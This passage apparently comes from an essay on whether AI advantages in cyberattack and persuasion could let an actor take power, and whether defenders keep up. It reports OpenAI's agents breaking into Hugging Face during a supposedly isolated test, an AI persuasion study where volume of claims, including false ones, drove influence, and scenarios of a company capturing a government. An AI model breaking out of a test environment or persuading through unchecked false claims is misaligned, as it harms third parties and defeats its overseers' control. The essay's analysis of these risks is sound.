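AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing one doesn't show that a model could successfully attack a well-protected organisation. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated test. The two models that completed AISI's simulated attacks came from different developers, so neither company was the only one able to do this for long.

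Persuasion is another ability that could give its owner influence before AI is good at everything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants weren't told which they were talking to. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

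| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they could then practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the people tested was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

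The AI's advantage came largely from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without the limit, it made about 37 factual claims per conversation instead of 12, but its persuasive effect was only about 40 percent larger. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

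In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

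These results show that AI can beat experts at one important social skill in text conversations between strangers, but not that it could win an election or talk a government into giving up power. The participants were paid to take part, whereas a voter can ignore a message instead of reading 37 claims. Friends and trusted politicians might also do better than the strangers in the experiment. Repeated conversations could make the effect last longer, but nobody has tested that.

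### What a narrow advantage still lacks

Taking and keeping power requires many things at once, and the scarcest can limit the whole effort. In the same way, experiments and human judgement limit research even when AI writes all the code. Someone who breaks into a power company's network still needs people to run the power stations. A persuasive AI needs an audience, and the owners of social networks and messaging services can deny it access. Governments also have courts, police and armies, which still work when a company has a better model.

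Cortés got most of his soldiers from local allies during the Spanish conquests, which suggests a way around such limits. An actor with a narrow advantage could likewise buy, steal or borrow what it lacks. Cyber capability and persuasion are particularly suited to this, since an actor could use them to break into other people's systems and win their money and support. This makes it more plausible that a company would capture a government, as in Kokotajlo's case, than fight it, although the company would still have to keep enough people on its side after they noticed what was happening.

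*The Free World Must Prevail*, in Situational Awareness, claims that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. The comparison also supports a more cautious view, because the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, needed aircraft to deliver them, and had political and moral reasons not to try. Superintelligence might overcome such obstacles by itself, but the cyber and persuasion results don't show that it would, because they concern much less capable systems.

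### Whether defence keeps up

In her talk on jaggedness, Toner argued that the order in which AI's abilities arrive affects who has power and who can respond. If all of these abilities improved together, people working on defence could wait for better models. If progress is uneven, AI may become good at attacking computer networks or designing dangerous viruses well before it is good at defending against either. So she wants people to push defensive uses as hard as they can now, so that these become some of AI's strongest abilities.

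In cybersecurity, the same ability often helps both defenders and attackers. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it or help a criminal exploit it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. But a critic quoted in the article points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Defenders can therefore fall behind even if defensive AI arrives first, because they take longer to deploy it.

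AISI treats the delay before open models catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace its vulnerable systems and starts the day a new closed model appears. If an open model matches the closed one four to seven months later, the hospital is exposed for the remaining five to eight months. A longer delay would protect the hospital but also give the leading companies more power over everyone else.

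Security fixes sometimes help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open model, could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had already found and fixed the flaws, so a faster update could have protected these users, but a better model for finding flaws would not have.
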